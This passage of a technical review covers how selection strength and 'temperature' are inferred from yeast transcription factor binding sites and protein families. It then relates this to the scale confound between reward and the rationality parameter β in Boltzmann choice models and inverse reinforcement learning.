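Mustonen and colleagues did this for Abf1, a factor with hundreds of sites in the baker's yeast genome. Mustonen and Lässig (2005), in *Evolutionary population genetics of promoters*, had already inferred selection from binding strength in bacteria. For Abf1, the team used data on which stretches of yeast DNA the factor binds to estimate how much each letter at each of 14 positions contributes to the binding energy. They measured E relative to the strongest-binding sequence possible, in units of the chemical potential μ, the energy at which the factor occupies a site half the time. Their data did not give μ in kcal/mol.

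When they scanned the DNA between genes, they found about 500 more low-energy sequences than chance would produce. Some low-energy sequences do arise by chance, however, so they kept only sites with E below 0.9 in all four of the yeast species they compared. That left 708. Of these, 347 overlapped with sites for other factors, where selection may act on several functions at once, and they used the remaining 361 to infer fitness. They report the result as

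$$2N F(E) = \log \frac{Q(E)}{P_0(E)} + \text{constant}$$

where Q is the energy distribution of the functional sites and F, in their notation, is already a log fitness.

The resulting fitness curve falls slowly with energy among the strongest sites and faster among weaker ones, so a mutation that weakens binding reduces fitness more at a site that is already weak. Geneticists use the term epistasis when a mutation's effect depends on the rest of the sequence. A mutation that weakens a site should therefore make a later mutation that restores binding more likely to spread. The comparison between species was consistent with this prediction, since binding energies had diverged less than they would have if the letter changes at each site had been independent.

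For sequences too weak to bind, the team assumed a constant fitness and estimated how far it was below the fitness of the best sites. They counted the sites that only one of the four species had lost (23 in the most distant species, 13 and 7 in two others) and simulated evolution with different fitness gaps until the rate of loss matched the observed rate. The estimated gap in 2NF was 6 to 9. If N is a million, losing a site lowers fitness by 3 to 4.5 parts in a million, and if N is ten million, by a tenth of that.

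Kim, He and Sinha (2009), in *Evolution of Regulatory Sequences in 12 Drosophila Species*, fitted a cruder curve to sites for seven factors in fruit flies, with one fitness for sequences that bind above a threshold strength and a lower one for the rest. N and the fitness difference s appear in their equations only as a product, so they report 4Ns, which ranges from 8 to 19 (the factor is 4 because flies carry two copies of each gene). This model predicted the differences between species better than one in which each letter evolves independently. It still did not fit well, because more sites were unchanged than it predicted.

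### Twelve factors with measured energies

Haldane and colleagues extended the approach to many transcription factors and replaced the free-form curve with a formula whose parameters have physical meanings. They obtained binding energies without using information about evolution, from in vitro microfluidic measurements of how strongly yeast transcription factors bind different DNA sequences. These measurements give the relative affinity of each nucleotide at each position, which can be converted to an energy in kcal/mol using room temperature.

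The sites came from a separate catalogue, which compares species to estimate the probability that each candidate site is functional. The team kept sites with a probability above 0.9. They had energies and sites for 25 factors, 12 of which had enough different sequences to fit a fitness curve.

They estimated the neutral distribution, meaning the distribution of energies that mutation alone would produce, from the DNA between genes. They counted how often each letter and each pair of neighbouring letters occurs there, and used these frequencies to calculate the probability of every possible site. Single-letter frequencies were not enough to reproduce the energies of real intergenic sequences. Using pairs gave a very good match except at the lowest energies, where functional sites make the real count higher than predicted.

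Dividing one distribution by the other gave a rough fitness curve for each factor. In all 12, fitness fell as binding energy rose. None showed a penalty for binding too strongly.

They then fitted a formula. If an organism has fitness 1 when the site is always bound and f₀ when it never is, a natural guess for a site bound with probability p(E) is the average of the two:

$$F(E) = p(E) + f_0\,(1 - p(E)) = \frac{1 + f_0\,e^{b(E-\mu)}}{1 + e^{b(E-\mu)}}$$

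The expression for p(E) is known in physics as a Fermi–Dirac function. As energy increases, F stays near 1 for strong sites, drops around a threshold at E = μ, and levels off at f₀ for weak sites. The team let b and μ differ from their physical values so that fitness could depend nonlinearly on the real occupancy. The model therefore has four parameters: b, μ, f₀ and ν.

The fit chooses the parameters that make the observed sites most probable. For sites with sequences g₁, g₂ and so on, the quantity to maximise is

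$$\log \mathcal{L} = \sum_i \big[\log P_0(g_i) + \nu \log F(E(g_i)) - \log Z\big]$$

where Z depends on all four parameters. Usually a computer would climb towards the maximum from some starting point. Haldane and colleagues instead calculated the likelihood at every point of a grid, because they knew that very different parameter values can fit almost equally well.

### The fitted parameters

The table gives five of the 12 fits, as Haldane and colleagues report them. When 1 − f₀ is small, S = ν(1 − f₀) approximately equals the total drop in ν log F from the plateau to the end of the tail.

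| Factor | f₀ | S | b, per kcal/mol | Where the sites lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REB1 | 0.999 | 18.2 | 0.794 | threshold |
| ROX1 | 0.993 | 335 | 0.398 | tail |
| RPN4 | 0.0001 | 1.58 | 2.0 | threshold |
| STB5 | 0.401 | 150 | 0.316 | plateau |
| AFT1 | 0.00005 | 3.98 | 5.01 | threshold |

Across all 12 factors, the sites lie on the threshold for six, on the tail for five and on the plateau only for STB5. The fitted value of b is above the physical value of 1.69 for RPN4 and AFT1 and below it for the other ten, which makes their fitness curves more gradual than the binding curve. The reported values of b are spaced as if they came from a grid whose neighbouring points differ by about 26%. The closest point to 1.69 on such a grid would be 1.58, which is the value for MET31, one of the ten, so the split is slightly less lopsided than it looks.

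The values of f₀ fall into two groups. Six factors have f₀ above 0.97, so losing one site would reduce fitness by at most a few per cent. Five have f₀ close to zero, so losing one site would be almost lethal. These near-zero values are doubtful. The data clearly favour a tiny f₀ over one fixed at 0.99 for only one of the five, RPN4, and a database of yeast deletions lists RPN4 as non-essential. The authors suggest that the fit may have been distorted by a mismatch between the measured energies and the genomic sites, which have three T's before their core at positions where the energy measurements show no preference. Yeast dies without REB1, but this is compatible with REB1's f₀ of 0.999, since small losses of fitness at many sites can add up to a lethal one.

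### When only S is identifiable

Substituting S into the fitness function gives

$$F^{\nu} = \left(1 - \frac{S}{\nu}\,(1 - p)\right)^{\nu} \approx e^{-S(1-p)}$$

The approximation holds when 1 − f₀ is small, and ν and f₀ then affect the distribution of sites only through S. For a site that is bound half the time, ν log F is −10.03 when f₀ = 0.99 and ν = 2,000, and −10.00 when f₀ = 0.999 and ν = 20,000. S is 20 in both cases, and no realistic number of sites would be enough to distinguish them.

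Haldane and colleagues checked this by repeating the fits with f₀ fixed at 0.99. For the six factors with f₀ near 1, the likelihood and S hardly changed.

If losing the site is very harmful, the approximation breaks down. With f₀ = 0 and ν = 20, S is still 20, but ν log F for the half-bound site is −13.9. The curve has a different shape, so the fit can estimate f₀ and ν separately. The scale confound remains, however, because this separation comes entirely from the assumed formula. The square root of F, with ν doubled, predicts exactly the same distribution of sites. The fit excludes this alternative only because the square root of a Fermi–Dirac curve is not, in general, another Fermi–Dirac curve.

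The fitted values of ν cast doubt on the separation. All 12 factors belong to the same species, so ν should be roughly the same for each. Dividing S by 1 − f₀ gives a ν of about 1.6 for RPN4, 4 for AFT1 and 250 for STB5, whereas Haldane and colleagues cite an effective population size for yeast of around ten million. They observe that the fits can explain why the sites vary so much despite strong selection only if populations are small. A simpler explanation is that the averaging formula is wrong for these factors and the fitted ν has absorbed the error.

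### Tail and plateau

When all the sites lie on one side of the threshold, the data do not show where the threshold is. On the tail, p is close to exp(−b(E − μ)), and if f₀ is near 1,

$$\nu \log F \approx -S + S e^{b\mu}\, e^{-bE}$$

The first term is a constant, which Z absorbs. What remains depends on b and on the product S exp(bμ), so a lower μ can make up for a larger S. For ROX1, moving μ down by 5 kcal/mol and raising S from 335 to about 2,450 would leave the predictions almost unchanged. On the plateau, 1 − p is close to exp(b(E − μ)), and

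$$\nu \log F \approx -S e^{-b\mu}\, e^{bE}$$

so a higher μ can make up for a larger S. In both cases b survives, because it sets how quickly the exponential changes with energy.

ROX1 and STB5 have by far the largest values of S in the table. Across all 12 factors, the six largest values, from 83 to 335, belong to the six factors whose sites lie on the tail or the plateau. S is not well determined for these factors. The fit tends to end at the edge of the limited range of μ it searches, and the value of S then depends on where that edge is. The 18.2 for REB1, whose sites straddle the threshold, is a much better estimate of selection relative to drift than the 335 for ROX1.

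### Why b can be fitted at all

The data determine b, a kind of inverse temperature, but not ν, the counterpart of the rationality parameter β. This is because b describes the shape of the fitness curve along the energy axis, while ν only stretches the curve vertically. As energy rises, p(E) falls from 90% to 10% over a range of 4.4/b, which is 2.6 kcal/mol at the physical temperature and 5.5 kcal/mol with the value fitted for REB1. Multiplying log fitness by any constant does not change this width.

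The width is informative only because the unit of energy comes from outside the evolutionary data. If the observer knew energies only up to a factor c, then replacing E by cE, μ by cμ and b by b/c would change nothing, and b would have no definite value. Mustonen and colleagues had this problem with Abf1. They could see that the fitness curve bends, but they knew energies only in units of an unknown μ, so they could not compare the width of the bend with the physical width. Biologists commonly estimate binding energies by comparing how often each letter appears at functional sites and elsewhere, and this method also gives energies only up to scale and shift.

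Similarly, suppose a Boltzmann agent chooses between meals of different weights, and its reward levels off at about 300 grams. An observer who weighed the meals could infer that weight from the agent's choices, but could infer the difference in reward between a full meal and none only as a multiple of the agent's temperature.

The other requirement is that the curve bends. Haldane and colleagues tested this by also fitting a purely exponential fitness function, F(E) = exp(−αE), which makes log fitness a straight line. They compared the fits by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which combines the likelihood with a penalty for each parameter. Lower scores are better. The exponential has one free parameter, the full Fermi–Dirac curve has four, and the version with f₀ fixed at 0.99 has three.

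For ten of the 12 factors, the better of the two Fermi–Dirac fits did better than the exponential. The margin was 36 points for REB1, 37 for ROX1, 20 for RPN4, and at least 8 for another four, including AFT1. A margin of 8 means the better model is about 55 times as well supported. For BAS1, CUP9 and MCM1 the margin was only 3 to 4 points, which is weak evidence. The exponential did better for MET31 and STB5, so the values of b for these two factors deserve little weight, including the 1.58, which is very close to the physical value.

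With an exponential fitness function, the steady state contains only

$$\nu \log F(E) = -\nu\alpha E$$

and only the product να is identifiable, even though the observer knows every energy in kcal/mol.

If f₀ is zero, the Fermi–Dirac curve has the same problem on its tail, because fitness there is proportional to exp(−bE) and never levels off. On the tail, ν is therefore also confounded with b. For example, ν = 2 with b = 1.5 predicts the same sites as ν = 6 with b = 0.5.

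## Interpreting a fitted temperature that differs from the physical one

### Two temperatures in one formula

For ten of the 12 yeast factors, the fitted b is below the physical value of 1.69 per kcal/mol. Because b is an inverse temperature, it is tempting to conclude that these sites evolve as if in a hotter system, with more noise and weaker selection. That would be a mistake, because the steady state contains two temperatures, with one Boltzmann formula nested inside the other:

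$$P(g) \propto P_0(g)\, e^{\nu \log F(E)}, \qquad F = p + f_0(1-p), \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{b(E-\mu)}}$$

The inner formula describes a protein binding to DNA and falling off again, with randomness that comes from heat. The outer formula describes how populations change over many generations, where the randomness comes from luck in reproduction. Only ν, the counterpart of the rationality parameter β, sets how strong selection is relative to drift. The binding parameter b appears only inside F, so it belongs to the part of the model that corresponds to reward.

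When an agent chooses among meals and its reward levels off at about 300 grams, b corresponds to how abruptly the reward levels off. A person doesn't choose less carefully just because their appetite fades gradually instead of suddenly.

| Binding sites | Boltzmann choice | Where the match is imperfect |
|---|---|---|
| DNA sequence, g | Option | A population moves one letter at a time, while an agent can usually pick any option |
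| Log fitness, log F | Reward, r | Growth per generation gives log F a unit, which reward may lack |
| Scaling population size, ν | Rationality parameter, β | The process of reproduction determines ν, while β has no such independent source |
| Neutral distribution, P₀ | The agent's tendencies before reward counts | Biologists can estimate P₀ from DNA between genes, while the usual choice model simply weights all options equally |
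| Binding energy, E | A measurable feature, such as a meal's weight | None |
| b, μ and f₀ | The parameters of reward as a function of that feature | Physics supplies a value to compare b with |
| Scaled selection strength, S | β times the gap between the best and worst reward | The match holds only when 1 − f₀ is small |

The most important mismatch is that experiments can give log fitness a definite unit, whereas no similar experiment defines a unit of reward for agents in general. If two strains of yeast differ in log fitness by 0.01, the ratio of their numbers changes by about 1% per generation in a population large enough for drift not to matter. Equal numbers become 2.7 to 1 after 100 generations. A biologist can therefore measure log fitness without knowing ν in principle, although the differences at binding sites may be far too small to measure in practice. A difference of one in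 a million would still have a definite meaning, but it would change the ratio by only 0.1% in 1,000 generations.

### What a non-physical b absorbs

If fitness rose linearly with the share of time a site spends bound, the fit should return the physical b. Haldane and colleagues instead assume that a cell only needs the site to be bound for some minimum share of the time, say 10%, and gains nothing from more. Fitness is then a step function of energy, which the formula reproduces with an infinite b, f₀ = 0 and a threshold at the energy where the real occupancy is 10%. That energy is (log 9)/1.69, or 1.3 kcal/mol, above the energy at which the factor occupies the site half the time.

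The general relation is easier to see in odds. Let n be the real occupancy of the site, and p the value of the fitted curve. Both are logistic functions of energy, so

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = C\left(\frac{n}{1-n}\right)^{b/1.69}$$

where C depends on the two thresholds. For AFT1, which has a b of 5.01, the exponent is about 3. A tenfold fall in the real odds of binding lowers the fitted odds about 900-fold, so fitness behaves almost like a switch. For REB1, with a b of 0.794, the exponent is 0.47, and the same tenfold fall lowers the fitted odds only threefold. The fitted temperature therefore describes how fitness depends on occupancy, unless some violated assumption, such as different selection at different sites, has distorted it.

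### A low b can mean strong selection

A gradual fitness curve has a gentler slope at its threshold, but it also keeps sloping further away. To see which effect wins, take the slope of log fitness, which gives the selective effect of a mutation per unit of binding energy. When 1 − f₀ is small,

$$\left|\frac{d\log F}{dE}\right| \approx (1-f_0)\, b\, p(1-p)$$

The factor b makes selection stronger as b rises. The factor p(1 − p) has the opposite effect away from the threshold, because a large b pushes p close to 0 or 1. The table compares b·p(1 − p) at b = 0.25, close to the lowest fitted values, and at the physical b.

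| Energy above threshold, kcal/mol | b = 0.25 | b = 1.69 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0625 | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.059 | 0.054 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 0.049 | 0.0020 | 25 |
| 6 | 0.037 | 0.000067 | 560 |

At the threshold, the low b gives selection about seven times weaker than the physical b. The two values give equal selection at about 1.9 kcal/mol above the threshold, and at 6 kcal/mol above it the low b gives selection about 560 times stronger. The physical curve is almost flat there because a site is bound only 0.004% of the time, so making the site slightly worse barely changes how often it is bound. The same figures apply at the same distances below the threshold, where the physical curve flattens because sites are nearly always bound.

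This explains why Haldane and colleagues conclude that selection is stronger than expected from the physics of binding for eight factors and weaker for four, even though b is low for ten.

Five of the eight transcription factors (ROX1, MET32, PDR3, CUP9 and MCM1) have a low b and sites on the tail. STB5 has a low b and sites on the plateau. The other two, RPN4 and AFT1, have a high b and sites at the threshold, where a steeper curve means stronger selection. Four factors outside the eight (REB1, MET31, YAP7 and BAS1) have a low b and sites at the threshold, so selection on those sites is weaker.

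The count is uncertain for three factors. The fitted values for MET31 and RPN4 are the two grid points closest to 1.69, one on each side, and their selection at the threshold differs from the physical expectation by only −7% and +18%. An exponential fitness curve, which has no plateau, fits the STB5 data better. Without these three, six factors have stronger selection and three have weaker selection.

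For the five factors on the tail, the size of the excess is also unknown, because the comparison changes b while holding μ and S fixed, and sites on the tail don't determine μ or S. For ROX1, the 5 kcal/mol shift in μ that left the predicted sites almost unchanged would make the ratio of fitted to physical selection about 640 times larger. The direction of the difference is more certain, because with ROX1's b, selection on the tail exceeds the physical expectation at any site more than about 1.7 kcal/mol above the threshold.

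### Population size as inverse temperature

Treating ν as an inverse temperature is open to dispute. In *Thermodynamics of evolution and the origin of life*, Vanchurin and colleagues object to Sella and Hirsh's identification of inverse temperature with population size. They want temperature to measure all the randomness in evolution, and drift is only one source of it. Environments change, and harsh conditions can raise the mutation rate whatever the population size. In their view, one can set the constant of proportionality between population size and inverse temperature only if the environment is fixed, in which case it is 1, 2 or 4, depending on how the organisms reproduce.

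The argument for the equation is that the model determines its constant. Once fitness means reproductive success, the exponent follows from the chance that a mutant takes over the population. Miyazawa (2016), in *Selection originating from protein stability/foldability*, derives the exponent for organisms with two copies of each gene. With fitness m expressed as a growth rate, it is 4Nₑm(1 − 1/(2N)), where Nₑ is the effective population size and N the actual one. Kinney (2026), in *Mount Fuji’s stubby peak*, likewise sets the inverse temperature to 2Nₑ when mutations are rare.

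A higher mutation rate also does not act like a higher temperature in this model. If every mutation rate doubles, the population jumps between genotypes twice as often in both directions, so the steady state stays the same. Mutation changes the steady state only when it is too frequent for the formula F^ν to hold. Vanchurin and colleagues also restrict the relation to mutations that do not interact, but the derivation of the steady state does not restrict the shape of F, and the Fermi–Dirac curve makes mutations interact.

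Biologists can also check the equation's consequences. *Mutation Bias Favors Protein Folding Stability in the Evolution of Small Populations* (Mendez, Fritsche and colleagues, 2010) uses it to show that, in a model, larger populations evolve more stable proteins and higher fitness. The paper cites computational studies in which bacteria living inside other cells, whose populations shrink at each transmission, have less stable proteins than their free-living relatives. It also cites experiments in which viruses and bacteria lost fitness after repeated reductions in population size. This evidence supports the direction of the effect but does not show that inverse temperature doubles when the population doubles.

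The objection from changing environments is harder to answer, because a fitness function that varies over time breaks the steady-state assumption. An observer who fits a constant fitness function may then attribute the extra variation to drift and underestimate ν. Treating a fitted ν as a summary of all the noise the model leaves out is therefore safer than treating it as a count of organisms. *Site-Specific Structure and Stability Constrained Substitution Models Improve Phylogenetic Inference* is similarly cautious about proteins, multiplying log fitness by a "selection parameter" that is only "conceptually related" to effective population size.

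### Berg and von Hippel's selection parameter

Biologists were fitting a temperature to binding sites before anyone derived one from drift. Berg and von Hippel (1987), in *Selection of DNA binding sites by regulatory proteins*, assumed that a site must bind its protein with some required strength, and that all sequences meeting the requirement are equally likely. This leads to

$$P(g) \propto P_0(g)\, e^{-\theta E/k_BT}$$

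where k_BT, about 0.59 kcal/mol at room temperature, is the physical unit of thermal energy. The selection parameter θ (usually written λ) has no unit.

The exponential comes from counting sequences, and the argument doesn't involve population size. If one letter at a site weakens binding by ε, the remaining letters must bind more tightly by ε to meet the requirement, and fewer combinations of letters do so. The lecture notes *Protein-DNA interaction energetics* define the parameter as the rate at which the logarithm of the number of sequences grows with energy.

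*Discovery and information-theoretic characterization of transcription factor binding sites that act cooperatively* (Clifford and Adami, 2015) presents this distribution as the one that departs least from the genome's overall letter frequencies for a given average binding energy. The parameter is then the multiplier on the energy constraint, as β is the multiplier on average reward in Jeon and colleagues' derivation.

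The steady state with an exponential fitness function, F = exp(−αE), also has this form, with θ = να/1.69. θ therefore depends on the product να, and the sites alone do not determine ν and α separately.

The observer can separate θ from the binding energies by using a physical measurement. Suppose ten-letter sites have three mismatches on average, spread evenly over positions and letters. At each position the preferred letter appears 70% of the time and each alternative 10%, so a mismatch lowers the log probability by log 7, or 1.95. If a mismatch raises the binding energy measured in the laboratory by 1.95 k_BT, then θ is 1. If the measured increase is twice as large, θ is 0.5.

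Berg and von Hippel used only six known binding sites for the Cro protein of a bacterial virus, and predicted the order of the binding strengths reasonably well but their magnitudes only roughly. *Selection of DNA binding sites by regulatory proteins. II* (Berg and von Hippel, 1988) also found reasonable agreement with measured binding for the bacterial protein CRP. *BayesPI*, a method for estimating how proteins bind DNA, gives the parameter a range of about 0.5 to 1.5 at most. The lecture notes report that most experiments suggest a value near 1, though the theory doesn't require it.

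Ma, Ezer and colleagues (2015), in *Reliable scaling of Position Weight Matrices for binding strength comparisons*, estimated a wider range, from 0.25 to 2.83, for transcription factors in yeast, flies and vertebrates. They interpreted the parameter as the factor's chemical stickiness, not as a measure of selection. The exact figures depend on their assumptions that the best-scoring 0.1% of sequences between genes are potential sites and that a site can tolerate an average mismatch energy of 6 bits (about 4.2 k_BT). But the range is similar in all three groups, and factors in one species share a population size, so drift cannot explain an elevenfold spread among them.

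θ varies along a Fermi–Dirac curve. It equals S·b·p(1 − p)/1.69, which for REB1 is 2.1 at the threshold and 1.2 at 2 kcal/mol below it. A single fitted value averages over this variation.

### Selection temperature in protein families

Protein researchers fit a similar parameter but express it in kelvin. *Predicting protein folding dynamics using sequence information* (Galpern, Caamaño and Ferreiro, 2025) defines the selection temperature of a protein family as the apparent temperature at which evolution selected the family's sequences. A lower temperature means that evolution has constrained folding more tightly.

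To estimate the selection temperature, they first fit a statistical energy to the sequences of a family. This energy has no unit and is higher for rarer sequences. They then compare mutations' effects on this energy with the mutations' laboratory-measured effects on folding stability. If a mutation that lowers stability by 1 kcal/mol raises the statistical energy by 2.5, the selection temperature is about 200 K. At a room temperature of 298 K, this is equivalent to a θ of 1.5. On the same scale, the range of Berg and von Hippel's parameter in *BayesPI* corresponds to about 200 K to 600 K, and Ma and colleagues' range corresponds to 105 K to 1,190 K.

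Many families have no suitable stability measurements, so Miyazawa assumes that mutations change folding stability by about the same typical amount in every family. If a family's statistical energies vary twice as much under mutation as those of the PDZ family, for which measurements exist, its estimated selection temperature is half that of PDZ. But if that family's proteins really were twice as sensitive to mutation, this estimate would be half the true value, and selection would appear stronger than it is.

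For proteins, unlike binding sites, physics limits the possible values. A chain must find its native shape before it gets stuck in wrong ones, which happens below its glass transition temperature T_g. The selection temperature T_s must therefore be lower than T_g, and T_g must be lower than the melting temperature T_m. *Selection originating from protein foldability* (2016) relates the three by

$$\frac{T_s}{T_g} = \frac{2\,(T_m/T_g)}{(T_m/T_g)^2 + 1}$$

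A protein that melts at 330 K and has a selection temperature of 200 K would have a glass transition at about 218 K. Miyazawa applied this approach to 14 protein domains. The temperatures all fell within a reasonable range, and the predicted folding energies agreed with experiment for five proteins.

However, a selection temperature in kelvin does not separate selection from drift. Apart from a small correction for finite N, Miyazawa equates 4Nₑ times fitness with folding stability divided by k_BT_s. At 200 K, each kcal/mol of stability corresponds to about 0.6 parts per million in fitness if Nₑ is a million, and about 60 parts per million if Nₑ is 10,000. A low selection temperature may therefore mean a large population or a steep dependence of fitness on stability.

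The fitted temperature may even be unrelated to population size. Marchi, Galpern and colleagues (2019), in *Size and structure of the sequence space of repeat proteins*, consider a rule under which all proteins above a minimum stability are equally fit and all those below it are lethal. Most sequences that pass are only just stable enough, because unstable sequences far outnumber stable ones. For long proteins, the distribution of these sequences is equivalent to a Boltzmann distribution whose selection temperature depends on the minimum stability. Fitness under this rule is either 1 or 0, so raising it to any power ν leaves it unchanged, and doubling the population would not alter the selection temperature.

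## Setting the unit of reward by assumption, normalisation or calibration

Protein researchers can express a selection temperature in kelvin because chemists measure folding stability in kcal/mol, without reference to evolution. An observer of choices rarely has a comparable measurement of reward. To get separate values for reward and β, the observer must supply the scale by assuming a value for β, fixing the overall size of the reward, or measuring β on a task whose reward is already known.

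### Assuming a value of β

Many methods set β to 1. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) lists several that leave β out of the formula, which has the same effect, and others that use one fixed value for every kind of feedback. Standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which infers a reward from people's comparisons of a model's outputs, also treats β as fixed, according to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026).

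Setting β to 1 defines the unit of reward as the difference at which a person chooses the better of two options 73% of the time. If a second person chooses that option 88% of the time, their inferred reward difference is 2, whether they care twice as much or are twice as consistent.

Theory does not determine the value of β either. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) derives the Boltzmann policy and the soft Bellman equation from axioms that include a stronger form of Luce's axiom, but an agent with any positive β satisfies these axioms.

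Some authors get a range for β by bounding the reward. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) bounds action values between 0 and 1 and assumes an error rate of 0.1% to 5%, which gives a β between about 3 and 7. This range fits a choice between options worth 1 and 0, where β = 3 gives an error rate of 4.7% and β = 7 gives 0.09%. But few decisions are between the best and worst possible outcomes. If the options differ by only 0.1, the same values of β give error rates of 43% and 33%, and a 5% error rate would require a β of about 29. The assumed gap matters far more than the assumed error rate, because a fiftyfold range of error rates changes β by only a factor of 2.3.

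### How a prior sets the scale

A Bayesian observer who puts a prior on β and infers it from the data does not necessarily avoid these assumptions. Suppose the observer considers β = 0.5, 1 and 2 equally likely. The reward difference between A and B can also be 0.5, 1 or 2, with prior probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, because the observer believes large differences are rare. The agent picks A 73% of the time, so the product of β and the reward difference is about 1.

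| Choices observed | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 100 | 12% | 32% | 56% |
| 10,000 | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Unlimited | 10% | 30% | 60% |

The observer concludes that β is probably 2 only because of its prior for the reward difference, which the final row repeats in reverse order. Three combinations of β and reward difference have a product of 1, and no amount of data can separate them. If the observer had thought large differences common, with probabilities of 10%, 30% and 60% from the smallest difference to the largest, the same choices would have made β = 0.5 the most probable value.

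With continuous priors, suppose log β and the logarithm of the reward difference are independent and normally distributed, with variances s² and t². Once the data fix the product, the variance of log β is

$$\frac{s^2 t^2}{s^2 + t^2}$$

and it never gets any smaller. If the two variances are equal, the standard deviation of log β stays at 71% of its prior value. The observer also divides any surprise between the two quantities. If the product turns out to be 100 times larger than expected, the median estimates of β and of the reward difference each rise tenfold. Assuming a value of β is the special case s = 0. If t = 0, the observer knows the reward difference in advance, and the data then determine β exactly.

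A prior on reward can therefore set the scale without anyone intending it to. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) present QVIRL, a method that infers a probability distribution over rewards, in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their priors give rewards a standard deviation of 50 in a simulated spacecraft landing and 1 in a simulated motorway, to roughly match the size of the real rewards. Their main experiments fix β at the value used to generate the demonstrations, so the scale does not depend on these numbers. They suggest also inferring β in future work. The priors on reward and β would then have to set the scale, and an estimate of β would partly reflect the choice of 50 or 1.

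Refitting with a different prior shows whether this has happened. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) makes this check with three priors for language models playing games with known payoffs. Its average estimate of the rationality parameter changes by at most 0.05, as one would hope when the payoffs are known.

### Fixing the size of the reward

In *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025) infer both payoffs and temperature from the play of two opponents in a game where one player's gain is the other's loss. They assume the players have reached a quantal response equilibrium (QRE), in which each follows the Boltzmann model and correctly anticipates how often the other plays each action. Their method, Blind-IGT, treats the payoff as a sum of known features weighted by an unknown vector θ.

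In a QRE, the log-odds of one action over another equal the difference in expected payoff divided by the temperature λ. Collecting these equations for both players gives

$$X\theta = \lambda\, y$$

where y contains the log-odds and X contains the corresponding differences in features, averaged over the opponent's actions. The method first estimates X and y from how often the players choose each action. Ordinary least squares then gives the ratio θ/λ, which is all that the equations determine. To separate the two, Virk and colleagues assume that they know the norm of θ, the square root of the sum of its squared weights. If the norm is 1, then λ is 1 divided by the norm of the estimated ratio. For example, a ratio of (0.3, 0.4) has norm 0.5, so λ is 2 and θ is (0.6, 0.8).

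The solution is unique if and only if X has full column rank and at least one player does not choose all actions equally often, so that y is not zero. Full column rank means that no feature's column is a linear combination of the others. Two players with ten actions each provide 18 equations, so the method can handle at most 18 features. The second condition follows from the first, because y = 0 would require Xθ = 0 for a θ of norm 1, which full rank rules out. Rock-paper-scissors fails both conditions, since the players choose each move a third of the time at every temperature.

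Virk and colleagues tested the method on randomly generated games with ten actions per player, five features, weights of norm 1 and a temperature of 2. They drew 10,000 samples of play per game and averaged the results over 50 trials. The comparison method uses the same least squares but multiplies the ratio by an assumed temperature.

| Method | Temperature used | Average error in θ | Error from scale alone |
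|---|---|---|---|
| Blind-IGT | Estimated | 0.124 | 0 |
| Known temperature | 2 | 0.140 | 0 |
| Wrong temperature | 1 | 0.503 | 0.5 |
| Wrong temperature | 4 | 1.045 | 1 |

The last column follows from arithmetic. Assuming a temperature of 1 instead of 2 halves every weight, which moves a vector of norm 1 by 0.5. Assuming a temperature of 4 doubles every weight and moves the vector by 1. The small remainder is sampling error, which also scales with the assumed temperature. If the sampling error is about 0.14 at the right temperature and mostly at right angles to θ, the total error should be about 0.505 at temperature 1 and 1.04 at temperature 4, close to the experimental results.

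Blind-IGT was given the norm of θ, which was 1, so it did not extract the temperature from the players' choices. The comparison method was given a temperature instead. Blind-IGT did slightly better even when that temperature was correct, presumably because knowing the norm removes any error in the length of θ.

Virk and colleagues also tested the method with wrong norms, in games where the true norm was 5 and the true temperature was 2. The estimated temperature was wrong by the same factor as the norm, from a tenth of the true value to ten times it, while the direction of θ remained accurate. More data does not reduce the error caused by a wrong norm, although it reduces sampling error roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of samples.

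A norm also depends on the units of the features. Suppose a traveller's cost is 3 per kilometre plus 4 per hour, which has norm 5. With distance in metres, the weights become 0.003 and 4, and the norm is almost exactly 4. If the observer sets the norm to 1 in both cases, the estimated temperature is 25% higher with metres than with kilometres, although the traveller has not changed.

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, use a normalisation that is easier to interpret. They fit language models' choices in three social dilemmas with weights on money, equality and the environment. They require the weights' absolute values to add up to 1 because the overall scale would otherwise be confounded with β. The weights are then relative priorities. However, if an agent that cared only about money came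 to care equally about the environment, without caring any less about money, it would appear to have halved its concern for money and doubled its β.

*Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* avoids the question of units by multiplying the fitted β by the average range of payoffs in a decision. If β is 0.5 per pound and the range is £4, the product is 2, and it would still be 2 if the payoffs were in pence. An observer can estimate this product without knowing the scale, but it describes how decisive the agent is in those decisions and does not separate high stakes from high rationality.

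### Calibrating β on a known reward

The observer can instead give the agent a task with a known reward r′, estimate β there, and then use this β to infer the reward in the task of interest. Ghosal and colleagues choose the β that makes the calibration choices c₁, c₂ and so on most probable, which means maximising

$$\sum_i \Big[\beta\, r'(c_i) - \log \sum_c \exp(\beta\, r'(c))\Big]$$

The maximum-likelihood β makes the model's predicted average reward equal the average reward the person obtained. For two options worth 1 and 0, a person who picks the better one 15 times out of 20 has an estimated β of log 3, or about 1.1. The standard error is about 0.5, so 20 choices give only a rough estimate. If the person picks the better option all 20 times, the estimate is infinite.

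*Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) shows how an error in β affects the inferred reward. The observer estimates the product of β and reward in the new task and divides it by the calibrated value β̂, so the inferred reward is β/β̂ times the true one, apart from sampling error. If β̂ is 20% too high, the inferred rewards are 17% too small, and if β̂ is half the true value, they are double the true rewards.

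This also applies when the calibration is accurate but the agent is more or less consistent in the new task than in the calibration task. Because of the scale confound, the change cannot be detected from choices in the new task, so the approach depends on β being the same in both.

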